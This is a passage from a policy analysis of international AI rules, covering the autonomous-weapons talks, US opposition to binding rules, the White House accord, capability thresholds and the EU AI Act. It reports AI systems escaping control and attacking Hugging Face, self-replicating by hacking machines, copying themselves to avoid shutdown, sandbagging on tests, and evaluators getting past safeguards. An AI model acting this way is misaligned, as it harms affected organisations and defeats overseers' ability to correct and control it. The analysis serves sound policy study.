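Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted that states had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that campaigners called the outcome the lowest common denominator.

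The Swiss have a point, because the earlier mandate covered only the elements of an instrument, while the new one covers the instrument itself. But the group still works by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a binding text in 2028, as they did in 2026.

### Which tier was harder to agree on

States seem to care more about how much a rule demands than whether it is a ban or a standard. The autonomous weapons talks do not support the common assumption that states accept standards more readily, since the safeguards that the American and Russian diplomats reportedly removed in September were mostly standards. A standard requiring a person to review every target that AI identifies would change how armies fight and slow them down, while a ban on using inherently indiscriminate weapons repeats a rule that armies already claim to follow.

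The deletions also weaken the case for a future ban. The ICRC wants to prohibit unpredictable weapons, so states would need to agree on how predictable a weapon must be and how to test its predictability. Without such a standard, each military could declare its own weapons predictable enough.

The talks are poor evidence about new prohibitions, because states have not yet seriously tried to agree on one. The seven countries' proposal specified no bans, and delegates at the November conference mainly argued about legal form. The CCW's procedure also explains much of the failure, since a majority as large as the one in the First Committee could have started negotiations if the CCW decided by majority vote.

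Governments might find it easier to agree on rules for civilian AI, because most would rather restrict companies than their own armed forces, whose limits were under discussion in Geneva. However, two of the countries with the most at stake in military AI could block an agreement there, and one of them, the United States, also hosts many of the leading AI companies.

### Is it twice as much to negotiate?

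A two-tier agreement needs a list of bans, a set of standards and a boundary between them, and each gives opponents more to dispute. Løvold reported that one person familiar with the September talks described them to the *Washington Post* as "death by a thousand paper cuts". If states had discussed only a one-sentence ban on autonomous weapons that target people, opponents would have had less text to dispute.

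That sentence would still have needed a definition of an autonomous weapon, which took the experts three years. A second tier can also make the ban easier to accept. A navy that relies on automatic missile defences will oppose a ban on all autonomous weapons, but it may accept a ban on some if its defences are regulated instead.

The Venice proposal would add more work than this, because states would have to agree on red lines, early-warning thresholds and what counts as a convincing safety case. The scientists would reduce that work by letting national frameworks differ, as long as countries recognise one another's. They also want an international body to start with a minimum set of measures, such as model registration, disclosure and tripwires (warning signs that trigger a planned response).

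The objection is strongest when states treat both tiers as a package and decide by consensus, because a dispute over one tier then delays the other. States could avoid this by adopting whichever tier is ready first, but the other might never follow.

### Could the easier tier crowd out the harder one?

New York's legislators deleted their ban on unreasonably dangerous releases and kept the reporting duties. A ban on autonomous weapons could be dropped in the same way if the talks end in voluntary guidelines in 2028. Governments could then say they had dealt with the problem, and campaigners would struggle to reopen the issue. Stop Killer Robots anticipated this before the conference, when it called a mandate for anything less than a protocol "a meaningless waste of resources", according to Løvold.

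Landmines are an encouraging precedent. In 1996 the CCW's parties adopted stricter standards for anti-personnel mines, which had to be detectable and, if scattered from a distance, had to deactivate themselves. Many states and campaigners found these standards far too weak, and their disappointment strengthened the demand for a ban. Nineteen months after the 1996 decision, governments began signing the Mine Ban Treaty, which they had negotiated outside the CCW. The United States, Russia and China stayed out of the ban but accepted the 1996 rules, so the minimum standards restrained armies that the ban did not cover.

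The precedent is only partly reassuring, because the 1996 standards were legally binding and the guidelines the United States prefers would not be. A country that rejected both a ban and binding standards for autonomous weapons would be bound only by the existing laws of war.

Crowding out is less likely under the Venice proposal because its standards depend on the red lines. A developer cannot write a safety case without knowing what its system must never do, so a government that adopted the framework would have to specify some prohibitions. But the scientists concede that they still need to build consensus on the red lines, so a government that wanted to delay could adopt the framework and wait for that consensus.

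## The case against binding international rules of either kind

The United States opposes binding international rules for civilian AI and for autonomous weapons. Its main objection is to who makes the rules, so the objection applies to bans and standards alike. Opponents of such rules can still want companies to test their models and hire auditors. The US government has asked six companies to do both, in a voluntary accord it offers in place of a treaty.

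### Why Washington refuses

Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI. The next day Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House's science and technology office, told the Security Council that worries about controlling AI were no reason to pause its development or "constrain it with new global governance structure", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

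One objection to binding international rules is that they limit national sovereignty. At the Delhi summit in February, Kratsios urged countries to reject global governance in favour of "real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). AI rules involve trade-offs, such as how much risk to accept for a new medicine, and voters can remove a national government that gets them wrong but not a UN committee. This argument is persuasive when a country bears the results of its own choices, but less so when the harm crosses a border, just as an upstream country cannot claim that its pollution of a shared river is a domestic matter.

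Trump himself emphasized the harm of slowing down. He said he would not stifle something that will be "bigger than the Industrial Revolution", and that the United States leads China "by a lot" and will keep its lead (ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI*, 2026). If he is right about the size of the benefits, a year's delay would deprive people everywhere of a year of better medicine and higher incomes. And if only law-abiding countries slowed down, the others would catch up. These are serious objections to a moratorium on self-improving AI, or to a rule that keeps a model off the market until its developer proves it safe, but they are weak objections to incident reporting, which takes some staff time and delays nothing.

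The administration also objects to compliance costs. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) defends a 2025 order as a way to avoid the "inconsistent and costly compliance regime" that the administration expected from differing state laws. But inconsistent rules are a reason to adopt common standards, and an international standard could save companies from repeating the same test in every country.

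Kratsios also distrusts central control, and said in Delhi that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). A supporter could add that a body able to stop any company from training a model would be dangerous in the wrong hands. Such a body might also be slow, since many UN procedures date from "an era of telegrams" (the Stimson Center's *AI on the Agenda*). This is a good case against a world regulator that licenses models, but it hardly applies to Costa Rica's proposal for shared terms and compatible incident reports, which would leave every decision with national governments.

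Finally, Trump believes the government already has the powers it needs. He said so on Truth Social, not at the UN, after Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking companies to improve their models more slowly. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* that Trump called the existential threat from AI a "hoax" and wrote that his administration had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

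This argument has some merit. Roytburg also reports that the administration stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, and that the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The government can evidently hold up an American model without a new law. But it uses these powers at its own discretion, so a company cannot know in advance what would trigger them, and foreign governments cannot count on a president to use them when their citizens are at risk.

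### Defenders need powerful models too

Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, gave the Security Council a different reason to be wary of restrictions. He described how his company responded in July, when OpenAI's escaped agents carried out about 17,600 actions against its systems. His team first tried closed frontier models, which customers can use only through the developer's service. The models' safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers, so they blocked the team. The team then turned to an Nvidia version of GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*).

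"The biggest risk is not powerful AI, it's asymmetry of powerful AI," Delangue said. He argues, roughly, that attackers will get hold of strong models, or the models will attack by themselves, and that defenders can keep up only if they have models of similar strength that do not refuse to help. In his view, rules that confine strong models to a few companies therefore hurt defenders more than attackers.

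A red line against systems that find software flaws very quickly would forbid a tool that defenders badly want. A baseline requiring developers to monitor their models after release would be impossible to meet for open models, because developers cannot see what people do with downloaded copies.

The argument rests heavily on one incident, and there may be easier remedies. A developer could verify security teams in advance and relax the safeguards for them, though a small hospital might never get verified. Attackers can also download open models and remove their safeguards. The argument works much better for hacking than for biological weapons, because a defender can sometimes repair a software flaw within hours, whereas a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture, even if AI designs it in an afternoon. Delangue also has a commercial interest, because his company distributes open models.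 Nvidia, which makes the chips those models run on, has now bought the company, according to Goodtech's *« Le danger, c'est l'asymétrie »* (2026).

Delangue asked for stronger global standards on monitoring and incident disclosure, including compulsory sharing of agents' full activity records, so he does not oppose all international rules. Openness is therefore a reason to reject certain bans and standards and to draft others carefully, but it does not support Washington's refusal of binding rules in general.

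### The White House accord

A week after his UN speech, Trump hosted the heads of leading AI companies and published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his administration's new name for AI. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which the White House now lists as SpaceX. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls and audits:

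1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats. Companies should also ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
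4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force on 3 December, as Stan (2026) set out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models |
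| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum company standards for the controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The order is slightly odd, because the auditors could start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check exist. The board committee might also meet before it has any findings to read, since the audits have no deadline. The White House says only that the companies "will aim to" hold that meeting (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*).

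The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignored it would risk bad publicity and angering the president, who might then use the powers he says he already has.

The accord leaves open the possibility of eventually turning its measures into laws or regulations, which could carry penalties. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the signing exposed a disagreement about this. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the work as finished.

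### A baseline without a regulator

The accord is in effect a voluntary baseline. It sets minimum requirements for a class of systems and lets companies sell any model once they have met them. It requires more than the laws of California and New York on outside audits, but less in other respects. Its four layers do not require companies to publish anything or report incidents to the government, and no test result would prevent a release.

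One sentence in the accord comes close to a red line. If companies must ensure that their models do not hack into other systems, then OpenAI would have broken the rule in July, however good its controls were. A regulator could enforce that sentence strictly, but the accord lets the company's own board decide whether there was a breach.

The accord also weakens part of the American case against international standards. The administration asked for outside audits and board oversight, so it presumably doesn't think they will stifle the industry. That leaves its objections to making such measures compulsory and to letting other countries help write them.

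### What voluntary rules do well

Voluntary rules are quick. The six companies had dates for their commitments about two months after signing, whereas government experts in Geneva took three years to define an autonomous weapon. Companies can also try out a measure before legislators make it compulsory, as happened with safety frameworks in New York. If the first audits prove useless, the companies can change them without amending a treaty.

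The accord came together quickly partly because it asks little of the companies. A company will more readily sign a promise it can interpret for itself than one a court will interpret. The comparison with Geneva also makes the accord look more impressive than it is, because Trump needed agreement from six companies in one country, while the diplomats needed it from 128 states.

Self-policing also depends on executives acting on warnings. According to Basu, *The New York Times* revealed on the day of the signing that OpenAI's leaders had dismissed internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers. The accord's fourth layer might help, since auditors would report to independent directors as well as to management. But if the directors also ignored the warning, nobody outside the company would have to be told.

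### Guterres's objection

Two weeks before the signing, Guterres warned about isolated, unverifiable and unevenly applied pauses in development. Xinhua quoted him as saying that if development should slow when the risks become too great, "we need more than good intentions". A pause costs a company far more than an audit does, but the accord can fairly be judged on the same three points.

The agreement is less isolated than a promise by one company, because six competitors accepted the same terms, but it does not cover Microsoft, Amazon or any Chinese developer. Verification is the most doubtful part. An outside auditor is an improvement on a company's word, but a foreign government cannot check a report that goes only to the board.

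The federal government's own reviews have a similar problem. An executive order of 2 June led to a separate voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, but the government kept the framework confidential. On 9 September, advocates asked Trump to publish it (*Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Secrecy has some justification when a review uncovers a way to make a weapon, but it is harder to justify for the rules of the review. Other countries have little reason to trust a process they are not allowed to read about.

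According to Xinhua, Guterres argued in November that people trust aviation, medicine and nuclear energy because governments held the makers to account. These examples support binding law, but much of that law is national, so someone who opposes a treaty could accept all three and conclude that Congress should pass a statute instead.

Even the leaders of two signatories consider voluntary measures insufficient. Amodei told the Security Council that managing these risks is "bigger than any one company", and Altman said laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone. Both promised to slow down if they saw a threat. ABC News noted that both companies had released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. The releases show how little an outsider can infer from a promise to slow down "as much as necessary", though they do not prove bad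 faith, since the models may have been safe.

### Systems built abroad

The best argument against leaving AI to national governments is that a country cannot protect itself alone. It can test every model sold at home and still suffer an attack by AI agents running in another country, or an epidemic that began there. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that AI beyond human control was a danger that "none can contain alone" (The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders*, 2026).

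Open models make national borders even less effective as a barrier. *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026) reports that Chinese models account for 41 per cent of downloads from Hugging Face. A strict American law would not make those models safer, and American companies that found domestic models too restricted could download a Chinese one. Trump's concern about China therefore gives him a reason to want rules that bind Chinese developers too.

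Defenders of the American position can reply that most of the danger comes from a few companies, and that their own government is best placed to supervise them. Good American oversight would indeed protect people in Kenya and Brazil without a treaty, but those people would depend on an administration they did not elect, whose president calls the worst risk a hoax. The argument also applies only to American companies.

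### Binding rules can fail as well

Real treaties often work less well than the universally observed treaty that critics sometimes compare with voluntary measures. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, and the largest military powers never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. An AI treaty could fail in both ways. Cheating might even leave the world less safe than before, if careful countries stopped their most advanced research while a less careful one continued in secret.

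This is a strong reason not to sign a treaty that nobody can verify, but a weak reason to prefer voluntary promises, because a government or company that would cheat on a treaty can break a promise more easily and with fewer consequences. The record is also mixed, since the ban on chemical weapons, which is backed by inspections, has worked much better. The case against binding rules therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors could detect a forbidden AI project.

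When an American official argues that major powers will stay out of binding rules, the argument is partly self-fulfilling, because the United States is one of those powers and could reverse any decision to stay out. China is not opposed to international oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), though accepting inspectors would be a much larger step.

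Other governments have to plan around that absence, so Anton Leicht's advice is more useful to them than Trump's speech. A middle power can't make American developers accept a treaty, but it can decide which models its hospitals and banks may use, and on what terms.

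## Can a prohibited capability be defined and measured?

States can enforce a ban on a capability only if independent testers reach the same verdict on the same model. The testers need a definition and something to measure, which could be the computing power used to train the model, its scores on tests of dangerous abilities, or its behaviour in use.

### Training compute

California and New York set their threshold at 10^26 operations of training compute, and the EU uses 10^25 to identify the general-purpose models it regulates most strictly. A developer can calculate a model's training compute before training starts, and an outsider can estimate it from the number of chips and how long they ran, so two testers would usually agree on it.

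The figure is only loosely related to danger, as Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-72B illustrates. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, concluded that an AI system built on this model could already copy itself. The model has 72 billion parameters, or weights, and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token:

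6 × (72 × 10^9) × (18 × 10^12) ≈ 7.8 × 10^24

The model is therefore below the EU's threshold and took less than a tenth of the compute that would bring it under California's law. If Pan and colleagues are right about what it can do, neither threshold covers it when it should. A threshold could also cover a harmless model, such as a very large one trained only to forecast the weather.

Compute thresholds also go out of date. Better training methods and cleaner data let developers reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold will cover a shrinking share of dangerous models.

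### Capability tests

In a capability test, evaluators give a model a task and score the result. This measures danger more directly than compute does, but it can overstate or understate it.

A test can overstate what a model could do in the real world, because the test task is usually easier than the real one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, makes this point about its own tasks in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. For instance, a model that can buy computing power in a test environment may not be able to buy it from a real company without anyone noticing.

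A test can also understate an ability. A model's score depends partly on its scaffolding, the software that gives it tools and keeps it working through a plan. AISI spent two weeks improving the scaffolding for a leading model and raised its score on hacking tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model itself. Two careful laboratories could therefore reach different verdicts on the same model, and a developer that wants a low score can get one by putting less effort into the test.

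Another possibility is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. AISI found that models can do this when told to. It had not caught any model doing it intentionally during its tests, but its detection methods were less accurate on a larger model with a more complex task. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore only mildly reassuring.

### Observed behaviour

A regulator could instead use activity records and incident reports to see what AI systems do in practice. This avoids the gap between tests and reality, but the evidence arrives late, and a model may be able to do something it has never done.

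Some researchers try to get the evidence earlier by giving AI agents an ordinary job in a realistic setting and watching what they do. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) tested more than 20 agents this way and measured how often and how severely they copied themselves without control. It found that an agent's success rate at copying itself is a poor guide to the actual risk, because an agent that is very good at it may hardly ever do it unnecessarily.

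Even a complete record of what a model did can be hard to classify. In one case from Anthropic's assessment of several cybersecurity incidents, Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. If a model in that position broke into a real company's computers, it would cross a red line defined by its actions but might not cross one that depends on intent, because it had reason to treat the computers as simulated.

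Another approach is to look for dangerous tendencies before they lead to a harmful act. Lee (2026), in *PRISM Risk Signal Framework*, had seven models choose repeatedly between two values, two types of evidence or two sources of information, and collected about 397,000 answers. A model would cross one proposed red line if it preferred security in at least 95 per cent of the choices that involve it. OpenAI's GPT-5-nano preferred security in 96.6 per cent of them.

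Another laboratory could easily check the result, but its importance is less clear because Lee concedes that nobody has yet confirmed a causal link between these choices and a model's behaviour in free conversation. The thresholds are also based on what was normal among the seven models, so the method would not detect a fault that all seven share.

### What experts would use each measure for

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts about several of these measures in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. The survey, which Oxford's AI Governance Initiative helped produce, ran in September and October 2024. They invited 379 people, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest AI researchers outside it, and 166 took part. Participants could rate 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

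The survey defined a red line as a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards, and a "capability threshold" as a level of capability that a developer may pass with adequate safeguards. A capability threshold is therefore a baseline.

| Statement | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
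| Training compute should help identify systems that need more scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| The limits of current tests make capability thresholds hard to set and evaluate | 1.21 |
| There should be red lines | 1.01 |
| If a system crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |

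The experts were fairly comfortable using compute to decide which models deserve a closer look, but not to decide which are too dangerous. Private-sector participants leaned slightly against even the first use, with a mean of −0.17 compared with 0.79 for everyone else. In a separate public consultation, 25 of 45 participants called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, and only three thought it sufficient on its own.

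The experts agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds, but they also doubted the tests outsiders would have to use. Schuett and colleagues did not ask whether testers could tell that a system had crossed a red line. The high score for pausing is unsurprising, because the survey had already defined a red line as unacceptable. The researchers also warn that asking so many questions about thresholds may have suggested to participants that thresholds are a good idea.

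### Has AI crossed the line on self-replication?

Self-replication is a good test case because several teams have tried to measure it. The Beijing scientists' wording would forbid any system that can copy itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai told each AI system to replicate itself on the same computer, then left it alone. They counted an attempt as successful if the system started a second system with the same functions that kept running independently of the first. The system built on Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine out of ten attempts, and the one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 70B in five. The team announced in December 2024 that both had crossed the red line.

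Three months later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, extended the test to 32 systems and asked them to copy themselves to a separate machine. Eleven succeeded at least once, including one with about 14 billion parameters, small enough to run on a personal computer.

By contrast, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models on the separate skills that replication requires, and reported that the models could manage few of the important ones. The Fudan team replied that the companies had published too little about their scaffolding for anyone to repeat the tests. The Fudan researchers had also tested open models rather than closed ones, because a copy of a closed model would still depend on the company's servers, and the company could switch off the copy and the original at once.

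Sceptics thought the Fudan task was too easy to count as crossing a red line. Computer viruses have copied themselves for decades, and the AI systems tested started with the files they needed and access to a suitable machine. In the sceptics' view, copying becomes dangerous when a system can find its own computers and money and keep its copies running while people try to remove them.

AISI's tests come closer to that definition. The tasks include passing the identity checks needed to open a financial account and buying computing power from a cloud provider. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 had a success rate of less than 5 per cent. By summer 2025, two models had rates of more than 60 per cent. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install copies and maintain access to them. AISI concluded that the models were unlikely to succeed in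 real conditions.

Much of the disagreement came from the definition, not the measurements. The Fudan team declared that Qwen2.5-72B had crossed a red line. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) measured almost the same thing in the same model, which replicated in every trial, a slightly better result than at Fudan. Yet the report put AI agents in a "yellow zone", short of red, on the grounds that capability alone was not enough to determine the risk. The benchmark *SOCK* (2025) used a third definition and found that models still faced significant obstacles to *persistent* replication, such as keeping track of context.

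The Beijing wording raises a further problem because, in the main Fudan tests, a person had asked for the copies. A developer could argue that the copying therefore had explicit human approval. A regulator could answer that the line concerns what a system is able to do, and that a system that can copy itself on request can presumably do so without a request. The second Fudan paper supports the regulator somewhat. Pan and colleagues also reported cases in which a system copied itself during an unrelated task, without explicit instruction, after learning that people intended to shut it down.

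### The 2026 results

The numbers have risen sharply since then. In May 2026, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, reported on agents that hacked into deliberately vulnerable computers and installed working copies of themselves. Within a year, the success rate of Anthropic's best models rose from 6 to 81 per cent, and that of OpenAI's from zero to 33 per cent, according to Live Science (*AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*).

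Claude and GPT installed copies of Alibaba's Qwen rather than of themselves because they cannot access their own weights, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*. A ban on systems that copy "themselves" might therefore not apply, although the result would be much the same for the hacked computer's owner. The study tested only whether the models could do this when told to.

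Outside experts told Live Science that the danger was still limited, since moving such large files across a company's network would probably attract attention. One of them, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, called the system "a worm with a planner attached". The experts worried more about criminals using agents to speed up ordinary attacks.

Smaller models would weaken the argument about file size. In October, Anthropic tested whether open models could spread across eight simulated household devices. GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Smaller models could complete individual steps but not the whole sequence. Anthropic estimated that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year.

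Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) noted that Anthropic had simplified the tests and removed some security steps. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, complained that the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the target machines without passwords. Nolan reported that he called the experiment "engineered to succeed". This is a fair criticism of any claim that household devices are about to be overrun, but a weaker one of the finding that GLM-5.2 can carry out the whole process unaided, which is what a capability ban would cover.

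AI systems crossed the red line on self-replication in 2024, by the definition used at Fudan. Nobody has yet shown that a system has crossed it by the sceptics' definition, because no published test involved a system spreading across well-defended computers and surviving attempts to remove it. Testers could apply either definition, so the red line can be made precise, but choosing between the definitions is harder. Fudan's would ban models that millions of developers have used since 2024, apparently without losing control of them, while the sceptics' would apply only once a system could already do what people fear.

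Drafters could use the looser definition as an early-warning threshold and the stricter one as the ban, much as the Venice scientists proposed. Even that might be too late for models that anyone can download, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Z.ai signed the Global Call, which lists self-replication among its examples, but the company cannot recall copies already downloaded.

### Lines that move

Governments and companies have been promising to define intolerable risks since the Seoul summit in 2024. Sixteen companies pledged not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. Twenty-seven governments and the EU promised shared thresholds. They gave two examples of worrying capabilities, evading human oversight and helping non-state groups develop chemical or biological weapons, but no way to measure either. In September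 2026 the co-leads of the UN Dialogue's safety work were still calling for agreed thresholds.

Companies have set their own thresholds and changed them. Anthropic's safety framework once treated self-replication as a capability that required its second-strictest level of protection. By late 2024, the company had reduced it to a "checkpoint", meaning it would note the capability but not automatically tighten its safeguards. In February 2026, it dropped self-replication from the thresholds for that level, Live in the Future reported. That month it also removed its binding commitment to halt development if its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, and replaced it with a more flexible "roadmap".

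The timing looks bad, because three months later Palisade published results in which an Anthropic model scored highest. But there is a reasonable argument for changing the threshold, since *Dive into the Agent Matrix* had also concluded that the ability to replicate is a poor measure of risk. There is also an argument for dropping the pause, because a careful company that stops alone may fall behind less careful ones. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a company changed a threshold because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient. If the threshold were set by law, the company would at least have to persuade someone else before changing it.

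Governments or companies could also agree on a limit on how capable models may be for now, and raise it as safeguards improve.

One possible yardstick is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A tester gives the model a passage and records the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. For a passage of N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N)

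If the model gave every correct token a probability of one quarter, its perplexity would be 4, as though it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

Testers who measure a model's perplexity on the same text with the same method should get the same number. Unlike training compute, perplexity also reflects improvements in training methods, so a developer could not stay within the limit merely by training more efficiently. But nobody has identified a perplexity at which a model becomes able to copy itself or help with a biological weapon.

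A perplexity limit would be easy to game. A developer could stay within it by making a model slightly worse at predicting text, which is not hard.

The limit could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. This can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

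### What test errors do to a ban

Even when everyone accepts the definition, the test will make mistakes. Imagine 100 models, 10 of which have a banned capability. A test catches 80 per cent of those 10, and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the other 90:

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the capability | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Lacks the capability | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

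A regulator who banned every flagged model would ban more harmless models than dangerous ones and leave two dangerous ones on the market. False alarms make up a larger share of flagged models as the capability becomes rarer. If only one model in 100 had it, the same test would flag about ten harmless models and have a one in five chance of missing the dangerous one.

A second test helps if its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it is equally accurate. If the regulator bans only models that fail both tests, it bans about one harmless model instead of nine, but catches only six or seven dangerous models instead of eight. If it bans any model that fails either test, it catches nearly all ten dangerous models but also bans about 17 harmless ones. Banning that many harmless models may be justified when the capability could start a pandemic.

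Mistakes in capability tests may well be related. A model that hides an ability from one test will probably hide it from the next, and two laboratories that use similar scaffolding will tend to miss the same abilities.

### Do baselines avoid the problem?

A baseline that bars the release of any model above a test threshold leads to the same errors as a ban. Many baselines require something less drastic after a bad result, such as further tests or stronger safeguards. The developers of the nine harmless models would then lose some time and money but keep their products. The experts favored roughly this approach when Schuett and colleagues asked them about thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm. They strongly agreed that a company should examine a system more closely before release if it exceeds such a threshold (1.49). They were neutral on using these thresholds as a strict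 rule (0.00), mainly because current methods of estimating risk are unreliable.

A milder response does nothing about the two dangerous models that passed the test. Only duties that apply whatever the result, such as monitoring a model after release and reporting incidents, would cover them. Those duties could expose the mistake, but that would help only if the first incident is not a catastrophe and the developer can still withdraw the model.

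Baselines that allow a dangerous model onto the market because its safeguards work add another source of error, because someone must also measure the safeguards. AISI has found ways past the safeguards of every system it has tested, although this took its experts about ten minutes in one test and more than seven hours in another, six months later. A regulator would have to decide whether seven hours is enough, and the experts in the Oxford survey agreed that it is still unclear which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A capability ban avoids this question because it applies regardless of safeguards.

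The easiest parts of a baseline to verify are those that don't require testing the model. An inspector can check whether a company published its safety plan, let in an independent evaluator and reported an incident within 72 hours. Inspectors would rarely disagree about these, but a company could do all three and still release one of the two models that the test missed.

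## How the EU enforces bans and minimum standards in one law

The EU's AI Act contains both bans and minimum standards, so the two can be compared under the same legislators and regulators. It became law in August 2024 and has applied in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, and duties for developers of general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks) followed that August. But the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce either the bans or these duties only on 2 August 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Act does not cover military or national-security uses.

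### The ten bans

Article 5 of the Act originally banned eight practices, and an amending law added the last two in 2026. With various conditions and exceptions, the ten are:

- manipulating or deceiving people in ways that cause significant harm;
- exploiting people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment;
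- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits;
- building face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras;
- inferring people's emotions at work or in education;
- using biometric data to deduce someone's race, politics, religion, union membership or sexual orientation;
- real-time facial recognition, and similar remote identification, by police in public places;
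- making realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without consent;
- making child sexual abuse material.

The list of bans mostly follows the human rights argument for red lines. It omits self-replication, loss of control and help with biological weapons, which dominate the scientists' lists. The EU covers those dangers in its minimum standards for the most capable models.

### Police cameras that recognise faces

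The ban on live facial recognition has three exceptions. Where it is strictly necessary, police may use the technology:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
- to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- to find a suspect in one of the serious crimes that the Act lists, such as murder or armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years.

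Police can rely on an exception only if their country has passed a law that allows such searches. They must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system, and get authorisation from a judge or an independent authority. In an emergency they may start the search first and apply within 24 hours, but if the judge or authority refuses, they must stop and delete the results.

Suppose a girl has been kidnapped and police think she is being taken through a railway station. With a judge's approval, they could scan every passing face for hers. They could not scan faces to find pickpockets, because theft is not on the list of serious crimes.

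The ban also covers only the use of live identification systems, so companies may build and sell them. When police search yesterday's recordings for a face, the Act regulates the search as a "high-risk" use instead of banning it.

A rule with a judge, an application form and a list of permitted purposes resembles a licensing system more than a red line. But the default is still a ban, so police may not use live facial recognition at all in a country that passes no law enabling it.

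### Emotion recognition at work

An employer may not use AI to infer workers' emotions, and a company may not sell a system for that purpose, unless it is for medical or safety reasons. This leaves several doubtful cases, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) settled some of them:

- The ban applies only to inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a way of typing. Software that judges an employee's mood from the wording of emails escapes it.
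- Job applicants have the same protection as employees.
- A call centre may not track its staff's emotions, but this ban does not stop it from tracking its customers'.
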